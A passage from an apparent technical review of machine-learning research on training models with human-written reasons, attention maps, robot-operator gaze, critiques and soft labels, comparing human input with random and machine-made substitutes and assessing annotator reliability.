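Training on written reasons can also teach a model to reason before it answers. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 18 tasks, including arithmetic, sentiment analysis and recognising paraphrases. For each task, they trained one copy of LLaMA-2-7B to give only the answer and another to write a reason first. GPT-3.5 wrote the training reasons, and the researchers kept only those that led to the right answer.

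Accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 tasks, including a drop of 9.2 percentage points on judging whether two questions mean the same thing. It rose by more than 40 points on all four arithmetic datasets, including 50.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In repeats of the experiment on some of the tasks, with other models and with reasons from GPT-4o-mini and a larger Llama model, accuracy still fell on certain tasks.

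To see what went wrong, Zhu and colleagues examined 100 cases that only the copy trained on answers got right. The written reason was illogical in 57 cases and missed the point in another 18. For example, one news item reported that the computer company Sun Microsystems had postponed a conference. The model reasoned about the company's decisions and classified the item as business instead of science and technology. In 23 cases the reason merely restated the question, and in only two did the answer contradict the reason. A model can often classify a text correctly without explaining why, and a poor explanation can lead it to the wrong answer.

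Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern by the difficulty of the task: reasons help on hard tasks and distract on easy ones. They measured difficulty in three ways. One was the length of the reasons that GPT-3.5 writes for a task, another was the length of those that the untrained LLaMA-2 writes, and the third was accuracy after training on answers alone. The last measure gives this relationship:

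change in accuracy = 0.673 − 0.803 × accuracy with answers alone

The paper prints the formula with a plus sign, but only a minus fits its results. With the minus, the formula predicts that adding reasons will raise accuracy by 51 percentage points when training on answers alone gives 20% accuracy, make no difference at about 84%, and lower accuracy by 9 points at 95%.

This relationship is weaker evidence than it looks, because accuracy with answers alone is subtracted to calculate the change it predicts. Rearranged, the formula gives accuracy with reasons as 67% plus a fifth of the accuracy with answers alone. The models that wrote reasons therefore tended to score between about 70% and 87% whatever the task, which was a large improvement where the models trained on answers alone scored 20% and a loss where they scored 95%.

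The length measures avoid this problem but give conflicting results. Gains rose with the length of LLaMA-2's reasons but had no significant relationship with the length of GPT-3.5's. Zhu and colleagues think that GPT-3.5's earlier training on similar problems may have distorted the length of its reasons. Alternatively, the number of steps in a problem may matter more than its difficulty. A model can write down and use the intermediate results of an arithmetic problem, but a hard judgement about the meaning of a word may not break into steps.

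Reasons had a more consistent effect on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Training on reasons improved calibration on 12 of the 18 tasks, compared with training on answers alone. On the five tasks where calibration improved most, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 51 percentage points after training on answers and 6 points after training on reasons. A 51-point gap could be dangerous for anyone who uses the model's confidence to decide when to trust it.

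### An early test of shortcuts

In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested whether training models to state reasons written by people stops them from relying on shortcuts. They trained models of 140 to 774 million parameters, tiny by current standards, to give an answer and then a reason. In one task, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The training data contained many shortcuts. For example, sentence pairs with the word "nobody" were unusually likely to be contradictions.

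Reasons often helped when models had little training data. One model trained on 1,000 examples scored 73.8% on test cases where shortcuts lead to the wrong answer, and adding reasons raised this by 2.0 points. Shuffled reasons lowered it by 2.5 points, so the content of the reasons mattered. With more data, reasons tended to make models rely more on shortcuts, although results varied between models and larger models usually benefited more. This partly matches the theoretical prediction that the benefit of reasons fades as labels accumulate, while the harm from flawed reasons remains.

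The kind of reason also mattered. The second task was a multiple-choice test of common sense, with questions such as where to get a dog. For one model trained on 1,000 examples, reasons why the right option was right raised accuracy on misleading cases by 2.2 points, while reasons why the other options were wrong lowered it by 3.7 points. The reasons why options were wrong were longer, but they still lowered accuracy when cut to the same maximum length.

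These models gave the answer before the reason, which may have limited the gains because nothing forced the answer to depend on the reason. Altabaa and colleagues' theory implies that a model that can attach a good reason to any answer may learn little from the reasons about how to answer.

### From step labels to automatic checks

Early work on judging reasoning one step at a time also used mathematics. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI in 2023, trained reward models on people's labels for individual steps in solutions to maths problems. These labels show where a solution goes wrong, but people have to read every line to provide them.

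Developers now rely heavily on automatic checks of the final result. A program compares the model's answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or runs tests on its computer code, and the model receives a reward if the result passes. According to *RLBFF*, recent open general-purpose models combine these checks with human preferences. The checks can be too strict, for instance rejecting "180 minutes" when the stored answer is "3 hours".

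Checking only the result works well in maths because a wrong argument rarely leads to the right answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, confirmed this for several language models on a set of maths problems. They found that it did not hold when models had to say which of two responses was better. A guess is right half the time, so a correct verdict is poor evidence of a sound reason. Flawed critiques accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44% of those from a smaller model built for such judgements. In one example, a model preferred the better of two accounts of the French Revolution for its structure and called both accurate. The human annotator had preferred the same account because the other contained errors.

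### Rewarding a judge for its reasons

Wang, Wang and colleagues use human critiques from HelpSteer3 to train judges, which here means reward models that write a critique before giving a verdict. A judge gets a reward of 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a correct one. A correct verdict also gets a bonus if the main points of its critique overlap enough with those of the human critique, which requires an overlap score above 0.5. For example, if the person made two main points and the judge makes three, including both of the person's, the score is 0.8 and the judge gets the bonus. If the judge's three points include only one of the person's, the score is 0.4 and there is no bonus. The score also falls when the judge adds points that the person didn't make, which discourages it from listing every conceivable fault.

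Another language model does the comparison. The researchers tested several ways to check critiques on 49 hand-labelled examples. GPT-5 mini judged 24 of them correctly without the human critique and 42 with it. The sample is small, but human reasons made it much easier to recognise a sound critique. The method can penalise a judge that finds a valid fault the annotator missed.

Most preference datasets have no human critiques. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained another model, on the examples that do have critiques, to predict the bonus, and used its predictions for the rest. They had to keep updating this model because the judge's style of critique changed during training. Giving the bonus only where human critiques existed worked worse than never giving it.

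The clearest test compares two 7-billion-parameter judges that differ only in whether they were trained with the bonus. The paper reports average accuracy over seven benchmarks as 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without, a gain of 3.2 points. But the seven scores listed for the judge trained with the bonus average 63.4%, which makes the gain about 1.9 points. That judge did better than the other on every benchmark. Conventional reward models of similar size averaged 65.7% to 68.7%, higher than either judge, although a 32-billion-parameter version of the new judge reached 73.0%.

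The benefit was larger when the judges were used to choose programs and train chatbots. In one experiment, a language model wrote eight programs for each coding problem and a judge picked one. The programs picked by the judge trained without the bonus passed their tests 75.0% of the time, slightly below the model's usual rate of 77.1%. With the judge trained on human critiques, the rate was 86.0%. The researchers also used each judge to train a chatbot, then had four other language models compare the two chatbots. On average, these models preferred the chatbot trained with the critique-based judge in 52% of cases and the other in 39%.

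Other work trains models on written feedback that humans did not write. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 stands in for the human expert and assesses short stories by a much smaller model. It writes a detailed assessment and then gives a score out of 100. Its scores vary by 4 to 5 points when it grades the same story repeatedly. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), a model revises its answer after receiving written feedback. It also writes its own critique of the answer and uses that to make another revision. Training rewards the first answer and both revisions, so the model can learn to write feedback as well as use it.

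The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) arranges such methods by how much of the feedback they keep, from the full text of a critique to a single number. The full text preserves the most information, but unlike a score, it may teach the model to follow any critique, including a wrong one.

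## Replacing human reasons with random, irrelevant or machine-made ones

A model can improve after training on human reasons without learning anything from their content. Adding a term for the reasons to the loss changes the training whatever their content, and adding reasons to a prompt makes it longer. To test whether the content matters, researchers replace the human reasons with random, irrelevant or machine-made ones and keep the rest of the experiment the same. In one well-known study, irrelevant reasons worked as well as human ones. In others, random reasons gave only part of the gain or made the model worse. Machine-made reasons have often matched or beaten human ones, but several of those comparisons also changed the length or format of the reasons.

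### How the comparison works

The test needs three versions of a model: one trained on labels alone, one trained on labels and human reasons, and one trained on labels and substitute reasons. Suppose their accuracies are 80%, 88% and 86%. Human reasons then add 8 points, but 6 of those points don't require human content, because the substitutes add them too. The version trained on labels alone is essential because it shows whether the substitutes help or hurt. If they had lowered accuracy to 76%, human reasons would beat them by 12 points, but 4 of those points would be there only because the substitutes made the model worse.

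Researchers replace human reasons with random or irrelevant ones to test whether the content of the reasons matters. They use machine-made reasons to test whether a person has to provide that content. If software-made highlights work as well as human ones, their content may still be essential, but developers can get it more cheaply.

### Looking at the wrong part of the picture

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a picture. Models often rely on the question alone. For example, a model asked what colour some bananas are may answer "yellow" without using the picture, because that was the usual answer in training. The VQA-CP benchmark exposes this shortcut by changing how common each answer is between the training and test data.

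Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried to correct the problem with human attention maps. To make the maps, people looked at a blurred picture and sharpened parts of it until they could answer the question. The maps covered about 6% of the questions. Each region of a picture gets a score from its map:

human score = average inside the region / (average inside + average outside)

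A region with an average of 0.6 inside and 0.2 outside scores 0.75. The method, HINT, also measures how strongly the model's score for the right answer responds to each region. When the human and model rankings put two regions in a different order, training adds the difference between the model's values for those regions to the loss. For example, if people rank the bananas above a market stall but the model's values are 0.2 for the bananas and 0.5 for the stall, the loss grows by 0.3.

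Selvaraju and colleagues reported that HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%, and concluded that the model now based its answers on the right regions. A related method, self-critical reasoning (SCR), uses people's written explanations to divide regions into important and unimportant ones. It penalises a model when the right answer depends more on an unimportant region than on an important one, or when the most important region supports a wrong answer more strongly than the right one.

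Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated both methods with misleading scores in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. For irrelevant scores, they subtracted each human score from 1, so the regions people had ignored ranked highest. For random scores, they drew numbers between 0 and 1, either just once or on every pass through the data. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

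| Scores used in training | HINT, test data | SCR, test data | HINT, training data | SCR, training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | 40.1% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% | 73.9% | 75.9% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% | 71.2% | 75.7% |
| Random, drawn once | 48.1% | 49.1% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1% | 49.2% | 71.9% | 69.6% |

Models trained on irrelevant scores performed within 0.3 percentage points of those trained on human scores, and none of the differences between kinds of score was statistically significant. Models trained on substitute scores also tended to get the same questions right as models trained on human scores, agreeing on about 90% of them.

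Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, meaning any change to training that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. "No" is a more common answer than "yes" in the VQA-CP training data but less common in the test data, so anything that weakens a model's tendency to answer "no" raises the test score. Accuracy on the training data fell by 8 to 14 points, as this account predicts. On the standard version of the dataset, where the common answers stay the same, accuracy with human scores fell from 64.4% to 61.3%. Selvaraju and colleagues reported a slight gain on that version, but they trained on all the questions, not only those with maps.

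To test the account directly, Shrestha and colleagues designed a penalty that uses no reasons. It pushes the model's score for every answer towards zero, whether right or wrong. With the penalty applied to 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CP, about the same as with the methods that used human input.

The results differed by question type. HINT's gain came almost entirely from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2%. On open questions, which ask for neither yes-or-no answers nor numbers, it rose only from 47.2% to 47.5%. For SCR, human scores gave 48.0% accuracy on open questions and random scores 45.1%, but random scores made up for this on yes-or-no questions, with 74.7% against 70.3%. Shrestha and colleagues tested only overall accuracy for significance, but the pattern suggests that human content had some value where a change in answering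 habits couldn't help.

Human scores also made HINT's explanations slightly more plausible. The correlation between the model's and people's rankings of regions was 0.10 with human scores, about 0.05 with random ones and 0.01 with labels alone. Even with human scores, the region that most influenced a right answer was among people's top three only 30% of the time.

### Methods that do need the right regions

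The 2020 result covered only two methods, and later work found others that do depend on the content of the annotations. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) trains a model to answer correctly from the important regions alone, be unsure when it sees only unimportant ones, respond little to changes in unimportant ones, and rank regions as the annotations do. The table gives accuracy on test questions whose common answers differ from those in training. For VQA-HAT, it covers only open questions.

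| Training | CLEVR-XAI (generated scenes) | GQA (photographs) | VQA-HAT (photographs with human attention maps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| HINT's ranking loss | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| VisFIS, correct regions | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random regions | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

On all three datasets, models trained using VisFIS with random regions were less accurate than models trained on labels alone, so the method's gains depended on which regions were marked as important. But only VQA-HAT has attention maps from people who were answering the questions. In the other two datasets, the important regions come from the programs that generated the questions, so the annotations contain none of the mistakes people make when they mark evidence. VQA-HAT also had the smallest gain, about 2.4 points.

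Some of VisFIS's benefit also needs no annotations. On the generated scenes, training a model to answer from random subsets of the regions raised accuracy from 36.8% to 39.1%. With the important regions instead, accuracy rose to 40.9%, so more than half of the 4.1-point gain came from practice with incomplete pictures.

Ying and colleagues also found that more plausible explanations went with more accurate answers when the explanations were highly faithful. In those cases, the model was right about 90% of the time if the explanation was as plausible as possible, and about 12.5% of the time if it was as implausible as possible. When the explanation was unfaithful, plausibility had essentially no relationship with accuracy. This is only a correlation, but it may help explain why making a model's explanations look more human often fails to improve its answers.

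Supervision can also fail because the model never receives the evidence. Many of these models work from a separate detector's list of objects rather than the picture itself. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that this list contained everything relevant for only 30% of the GQA training questions. If the detector misses a cow, the annotation may direct the model to a different object at the same spot. Reich and Schultz added the missing objects to the training data and checked that each marked object was the right one. They then tested attention supervision on questions with complete evidence and answer frequencies that differed from those in training. Compared with a model trained without attention supervision, supervision lowered accuracy by 0.7 points before the correction and raised it by 3.6 points afterward.

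The same correction did not consistently help with the human attention maps in VQA-HAT. Reich and Schultz point out that VQA-HAT's object annotations are much sparser and that its questions often require common sense. Their second paper, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), reports that models also exploit shortcuts in tests with changed answer frequencies. Higher accuracy on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model has started to use the right part of the picture.

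### Teaching robots with human gaze

*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit from human attention. Twenty people operated robot arms while watching the robot's camera feed, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The dataset contains 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks, such as putting a cup on a plate or opening a rice cooker. The researchers used it to train policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

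They divided each image into patches and calculated the share of gaze, G, that fell on each patch. The policy has its own attention share, S, for each patch. Training adds a penalty for the difference to the usual loss for imitating the person's movements:

penalty = λ × [G₁ × ln(G₁/S₁) + … + G_N × ln(G_N/S_N)]

Suppose 90% of the gaze is on the cup and 10% on the plate. If the policy splits its attention equally between them, the sum in brackets is 0.37. If it gives the cup 80%, the sum falls to 0.04. λ sets the strength of the penalty. The finished robot works without an eye tracker.

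In 100 trials on each of 18 tasks, gaze raised the average success rate from 48.1% to 58.6% and improved every task. In the half of the trials where the scene was changed, for example by moving objects or adding unfamiliar ones, the rate rose from 40.3% to 50.3%. For six of the tasks, Pani and colleagues also tried other attention targets and stronger penalties.

| Attention target | Average success on six tasks |
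|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Equal attention to every patch | 49.5% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| Software's estimate of what draws attention | 67.2% |
| Real gaze, λ = 0.001 | 73.5% |
| Real gaze, λ = 0.01 | 58.0% |
| Real gaze, λ = 10 | 38.0% |

Targets without useful content made the robots perform worse, and real gaze beat the software's estimate by 6.3 points. But the strength of the penalty mattered more than the source of the targets. At ten times the best strength, the policy did slightly worse than with no penalty, and at the highest strength it lost more than 20 points. People look at what they need at that moment, which isn't always everything the robot needs, so a strong penalty probably makes the policy ignore useful parts of the image.

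The comparison didn't include random targets or gaze from a different demonstration. Equal attention and attention to the centre are uninformative, but they don't direct the policy to the wrong object as Shrestha and colleagues' irrelevant scores did. If every target was applied at the strength that suited real gaze, the comparison also favoured real gaze. But the real-gaze targets were imperfect. People saw one camera view at a time, so the researchers had to calculate the matching point in the others. For the wrist cameras, this failed in 20% to 30% of cases, and training used the centre of the image instead.

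### Why the content mattered for robots

The tests probably explain much of the difference. On VQA-CP, a model scores higher if it unlearns which answers were common, so almost any disturbance helps. The robot trials have no such benefit, and an uninformative target just hinders the model. Ying and colleagues' results on VQA-HAT support this explanation. HINT's ranking loss no longer beat labels alone when yes-or-no questions were excluded.

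The data also differ. In *GazeAct*, every demonstration included the gaze of the person performing the action, recorded as they acted. The attention maps for VQA covered less than a tenth of the questions, and the detector often missed the objects people had looked at.

Supervising attention failed in one study and worked in another, so it doesn't explain the contrast. Selvaraju and colleagues scored 39.4% on VQA-CP with it, no better than without it. They argued that a model can attend to the right region without using it in later layers. Pani and colleagues succeeded by supervising attention in the last layer that combines language with images. Neither team varied the test, the data and the method separately, so it's uncertain how much each matters.

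### Highlights made by software

For text, researchers had already tried substitutes in 2010. Yessenalina, Choi and Cardie (2010), in *Automatically generating annotator rationales to improve sentiment classification*, used Zaidan and colleagues' film reviews and their method of training on reviews with highlights deleted. They replaced the human highlights with three kinds of substitute:

- Sentences that a program called OpinionFinder judged to express an opinion.
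- Sentences with words from a list of about 8,000 positive, negative and neutral words.
- A random 25% of the sentences in each review, about the same share as people had highlighted.

For the first two, they kept only sentences whose sentiment agreed with the label of the whole review.

| Highlights | Overlap with human highlights (F-score) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.6% |
| Random sentences | 27.3% | 90.0% |
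| Word list | 52.6% | 91.4% |
| OpinionFinder | 49.5% | 91.8% |
| Human | – | 91.6% |
| Human and OpinionFinder | – | 92.5% |

The automatic highlights were as useful as the human ones, although the two only partly overlapped. One possible reason is that the classifier adds up the weights of separate words, so a positive phrase made of negative words could mislead it even though a person would understand it. For example, in a positive film review, the human annotator highlighted "just about impossible to hate", but OpinionFinder skipped it.

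Random highlights also helped, but significantly less than human ones. On four sets of product reviews, which had no human highlights, random sentences raised accuracy by an average of 1.3 points, OpinionFinder by 1.4 and the word list by 1.8. Yessenalina and colleagues suggest that almost any sentence in a product review is a good highlight. The reviews were six to nine sentences long, and about 78% of sentences in product reviews express opinions, compared with about 25% in film reviews. Random highlights are therefore a poor control when most of the text is relevant.

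The automatic highlights still relied on human knowledge, because people had built the word list and labelled the reviews. In effect, one list for all reviews replaced thousands of highlights made for individual reviews. This worked because sentiment words mean much the same in most reviews. The approach would be harder to use on a task without such a list.

### Explanations in prompts

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in a prompt. Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Can language models learn from explanations in context?*, added human-written explanations to such examples for 40 difficult tasks. Their controls included the same explanations with the words scrambled, explanations that belonged to other examples, and true statements that didn't explain the answer. The real explanations helped only large models, but they helped more than the controls did, which suggests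 that the link between an example and its explanation mattered, not just the extra words.

A further explanation may be unnecessary when the examples already contain the reasoning. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models prompts with eight worked maths problems. One prompt showed only correct solutions, another showed a wrong solution before each correct one, and a third also included GPT-4's explanation of each mistake.

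In one problem, a box holds 4 bags of 20 cookies, and each cookie has 20 calories. The wrong solution finds 400 calories per bag and then divides by 4, which gives 100 for the box. The correct solution multiplies 80 cookies by 20 calories to get 1,600. The explanation is that the wrong solution divides where it should multiply, but a reader can see this by comparing the two solutions.

Prompts without explanations beat prompts with them in 88% of the combinations of model, dataset and task. The average advantage was 1.9 points for solving new problems and 2.2 points for correcting wrong answers. Four experts also rated a sample of the models' own explanations from 0 to 2. The average rating was 1.01 when the prompt included example explanations and 0.98 when it showed only the wrong and right solutions, so the models could evidently work out most of what the explanations contained.

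Alazraki and colleagues tested whether the wrong solutions helped only by making the prompt longer. They added six more correct examples to the prompt that had only correct solutions, making the two prompts about the same length, and the prompt with mistakes still did better in over 80% of cases. They didn't run a similar test on the explanations, such as replacing each one with neutral text of equal length, so the explanations may have done harm because of their content or because they put more text between the two solutions. GPT-4 wrote the explanations, so the result doesn't show how a good teacher's explanations would compare.

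### Expert reasons against machine reasons

*Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (Itoku, Theil and colleagues, 2025) compared reasons written by people with reasons written by a language model. The task was to decide whether one concept is essential to another, for example whether mentoring requires verbal communication. Four annotators at Amazon judged 973 pairs and were unanimous on only 22%. They settled their disagreements in discussion and wrote down 314 reasons. The researchers then tested Claude models with detailed instructions alone, and with ten examples that included either these reasons or model-written ones. The table gives F1 scores averaged across the two possible answers.

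| Model | Instructions only | With 10 human reasons | With 10 machine reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended reasoning | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

Every model in this test scored higher with machine-made reasons than with human ones. Human reasons helped the two older models but greatly lowered the scores of the newest, by 24% in the version with extended reasoning. Machine-made reasons also lowered its scores, but by less. With ten examples, the strongest model therefore did best when the prompt included no example reasons.

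Itoku and colleagues report that automation improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's performance by 34%, compared with 15% for prompts that people had optimised. These percentages don't isolate the effect of the reasons. The 15% matches the rise from 0.62 to 0.71 when people expanded a one-sentence instruction, and the 34% matches the rise from 0.62 to 0.83 when machine-written instructions and reasons together replaced that sentence.

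The comparison between human and machine reasons was also unequal. For the mentoring example, the human reason is one sentence about setting expectations, sharing knowledge and giving feedback, while the machine reason is a list of more than 20 points that follows the steps in the instructions. An optimiser wrote six candidates for each machine reason and kept those that worked best in validation tests, but the human reasons weren't selected this way. The annotators also wrote their reasons while resolving disagreements, so those examples may have been unusually hard or ambiguous.

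With more examples, the machine-made reasons beat the instructions alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 0.95 with 300 examples, and its extended reasoning version reached 0.97 with 200. But no prompt had the same examples and labels without the reasons, so some or all of the gain may come from the labels, which the human experts provided.

### How much of the gain depends on people

Where an experiment includes a version without reasons, the results show how much of the human gain a substitute retains.

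| Experiment | Substitute | Share of the human gain retained |
|---|---|---|
| HINT on VQA-CP | Irrelevant regions | 98% |
| Film reviews | Random sentences | 47% |
| Film reviews | OpinionFinder's sentences | 106% |
| Robot tasks | Software's estimate of attention | 55% |
| VisFIS with human attention maps | Random regions | None: worse than labels alone |

Relevant content clearly mattered for the robots and VisFIS, and it accounted for about half of the gain on film reviews. The evidence that a person must supply that content is much weaker. A word list, a question generator or a language model can often provide it, as GPT-3.5 did for the arithmetic gains that Zhu and colleagues reported. People have the advantage when they know something the software can't infer, such as where an operator needs to look next or which standard an annotator applied.

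A fair control keeps the examples and labels the same and matches the reasons in number, length and format. Shuffling the human reasons among examples with the same label meets most of these conditions, because it preserves the wording and breaks only the link between each reason and its example. Models did much worse with shuffled reasons than with the original ones in experiments by Just and colleagues and by Ross, Peters and Marasović. But shuffled reasons can also mislead a model, so these differences may overstate how much the original reasons helped.

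Each version also needs the same amount of tuning. A penalty strength chosen for human gaze may be wrong for random targets, and comparing the best of six machine reasons with a person's first attempt favours the machine. The version trained on labels alone should get ordinary regularisation, tuned just as carefully. Otherwise researchers may credit human reasons with a gain that a simple penalty would have produced.

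## The reliability of people who give labels and reasons

The experiments so far mostly take people's labels and reasons as given. But people often disagree with each other about both, and sometimes with their own earlier answers. Their feedback also moves towards what an AI has just shown them. Training on the full spread of people's answers can help a model reflect their disagreement, although on English hate speech data random highlights brought much of the same benefit. Asking for reasons may also make answers more accurate before any training starts. Crowd workers who had to back each answer with a quotation answered more accurately, even though the researchers ignored the quotations.

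### How far annotators agree

Two annotators sometimes choose the same label by luck, so researchers usually correct agreement for chance. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose annotators choose among three labels and use each one equally often. Two answers picked at random would then differ 67% of the time. If two annotators labeling the same post differ 39% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.39/0.67, or 0.42. With two labels used equally often, chance disagreement is 50%, so the same 39% would give an alpha of 0.22. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones.

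*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the values for two hate speech datasets whose annotators supplied both labels and highlights. HateXplain is an English dataset used in much of the work on supervising attention. HateBRXplain contains Portuguese comments about Brazilian politicians.

| | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators per text | 3 | 2 experts |
| Possible labels | 3 | 2 |
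| Alpha for labels | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Alpha for highlights | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Overlap between annotators' highlights | 0.35 | 0.67 |

Overlap is the number of words both people marked, divided by the number at least one of them marked. If two people each mark six words and have three in common, their overlap is 3/9, or 0.33.

Only the Portuguese labels pass Krippendorff's lower threshold. The Portuguese annotators were experts and had a simpler choice to make, so the gap in agreement between the datasets doesn't show that one language or set of posts is clearer than the other.

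People can also agree on the evidence and still choose different labels. In one English post about immigration, all three annotators highlighted the same four words. Two called the post hate speech, while the third, who had also highlighted an insult, called it merely offensive.

Judgements of a model's explanations vary too. Muscato and colleagues asked five people to rate the words a model highlighted in 40 posts from 1 to 5, and found little agreement. For a sexist joke about girls who join the Boy Scouts, the five plausibility ratings were 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The raters also scored faithfulness, but they had to guess, because nobody can tell from reading the highlighted words whether they influenced the model.

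### How often people repeat their own choice

A person's answer can also change from one day to the next. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Only one response in each pair drew on stored information about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of these pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

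They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had first called it "slightly better". With so few people, the true rates could easily be ten points higher or lower.

Inconsistency of this kind limits a reward model's measured accuracy. Suppose each person has a stable preference, but their label reflects it only 80% of the time. Two labels for the same preference will then agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), ignoring ties. A model that predicted every stable preference correctly would match only 80% of the labels, because the other 20% would be people's mistakes.

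The researchers therefore trained and tested their own reward model only on the "much better" pairs. It predicted 72.8% of those choices. By the same reasoning, the ceiling for these pairs is about 85%, so the model still had room to improve. But leaving out the "slightly better" pairs also removes the choices people found hard.

### Keeping the disagreement

Developers usually reduce several people's answers to one label by majority vote. A soft label keeps the distribution instead. If two of three annotators call a post hate speech and one calls it offensive, the soft label is 0.67 for hate speech and 0.33 for offensive. Training can then use this loss:

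loss = −(q₁ × ln p₁ + … + q_K × ln p_K)

Here q₁ is the share of annotators who chose the first label, p₁ is the probability the model assigns to that label, and K is the number of labels. The table shows the loss for the post above, assuming the model assigns the remaining probability to "offensive".

| Model's probability for hate speech | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
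|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.03 |

A model trained on the majority label can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident in that label, whereas a model trained on soft labels has the lowest loss when its probabilities match the share of annotators who chose each label.

In an influential early test of image classifiers, Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2019) collected about 50 judgements for each of 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles. Classifiers trained on the distribution of judgements for each photograph, known as a soft label, did better on unfamiliar kinds of images than classifiers trained on single labels, and were more robust to deliberately altered pictures. But few datasets have 50 answers per item. With three annotators, a soft label can only be unanimous, two to one, or an even three-way split, and one careless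 answer can make a clear case look disputed.

### What soft labels and highlights changed

Muscato and colleagues extended the idea from labels to highlights. A soft highlight records how many annotators marked each word, while a usual highlight keeps only the words a majority marked. The researchers retrained two existing methods, Supervised Rational Attention and masked rationale prediction (the basis of BERT-MRP), with several versions of the labels and highlights.

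They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how well the predictions matched the spread of human answers. It is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows with the difference between them. The table gives their results for Supervised Rational Attention. Accuracy is measured against the majority label, and overlap is the thresholded score from the earlier work on that method.

| Labels and highlights used in training | English: accuracy | English: divergence | English: overlap | Portuguese: accuracy | Portuguese: divergence | Portuguese: overlap |
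|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels, majority highlights | 69.6% | 0.180 | 0.539 | 90.4% | 0.061 | 0.716 |
| Majority labels, words that anyone marked | 67.4% | 0.124 | 0.484 | 89.7% | 0.063 | 0.321 |
| Majority labels, random words | 65.9% | 0.131 | 0.557 | 90.4% | 0.061 | 0.373 |
| Soft labels and highlights, cross-entropy loss | 68.7% | 0.118 | 0.372 | 89.6% | 0.049 | 0.105 |
| Soft labels and highlights, KL loss | 68.4% | 0.120 | 0.530 | 90.9% | 0.048 | 0.429 |

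The two soft versions use different formulas to penalise predictions that depart from the human distribution. On the English data, both brought the model's predictions much closer to the spread of human answers and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the Portuguese data, the improvement was smaller in absolute terms, and accuracy fell slightly with one formula and rose slightly with the other. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so a one-point difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

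Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer versions capture variation in human judgement, but the results for random words make this doubtful for the English data. The model given random words was trained on majority labels, and the words contain no information about how annotators differ. Its divergence still fell by 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the better soft version. The random highlights probably made the model's predictions less confident, which brings them closer to the labels of a divided group of annotators whether or not the model can identify the posts that divide them. On the Portuguese data, random words brought no such benefit, so the improvement there is better evidence that the soft input itself helped.

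Random words also scored about the same as majority highlights on the English overlap measure (0.557 against 0.539), while accuracy fell by almost four points. On the Portuguese data, random words scored far lower than majority highlights. A good overlap score on one dataset is therefore not always good evidence that a model has learned which words people consider important. On a measure that uses the full ranking of words, random words scored lower than majority highlights on the English data too (0.681 against 0.753).

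The results also depended on the method. With masked rationale prediction, soft training moved predictions slightly further from the spread of human labels on both datasets. On the English data, the version of this method trained on majority labels and highlights was 70.4% accurate, with a divergence of 0.125. Its predictions were almost as close to the human spread as those of the other method's soft versions, and they were more accurate.

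A soft model's predictions can still differ greatly from its annotators' labels. For the immigration post, two thirds of the annotators chose hate speech and one third chose offensive, but the soft version of Supervised Rational Attention gave hate speech a probability of 0.3 and offensive 0.7. It did highlight a wider range of words, including some that only the third annotator had marked.

### Feedback that resembles the model's reasoning

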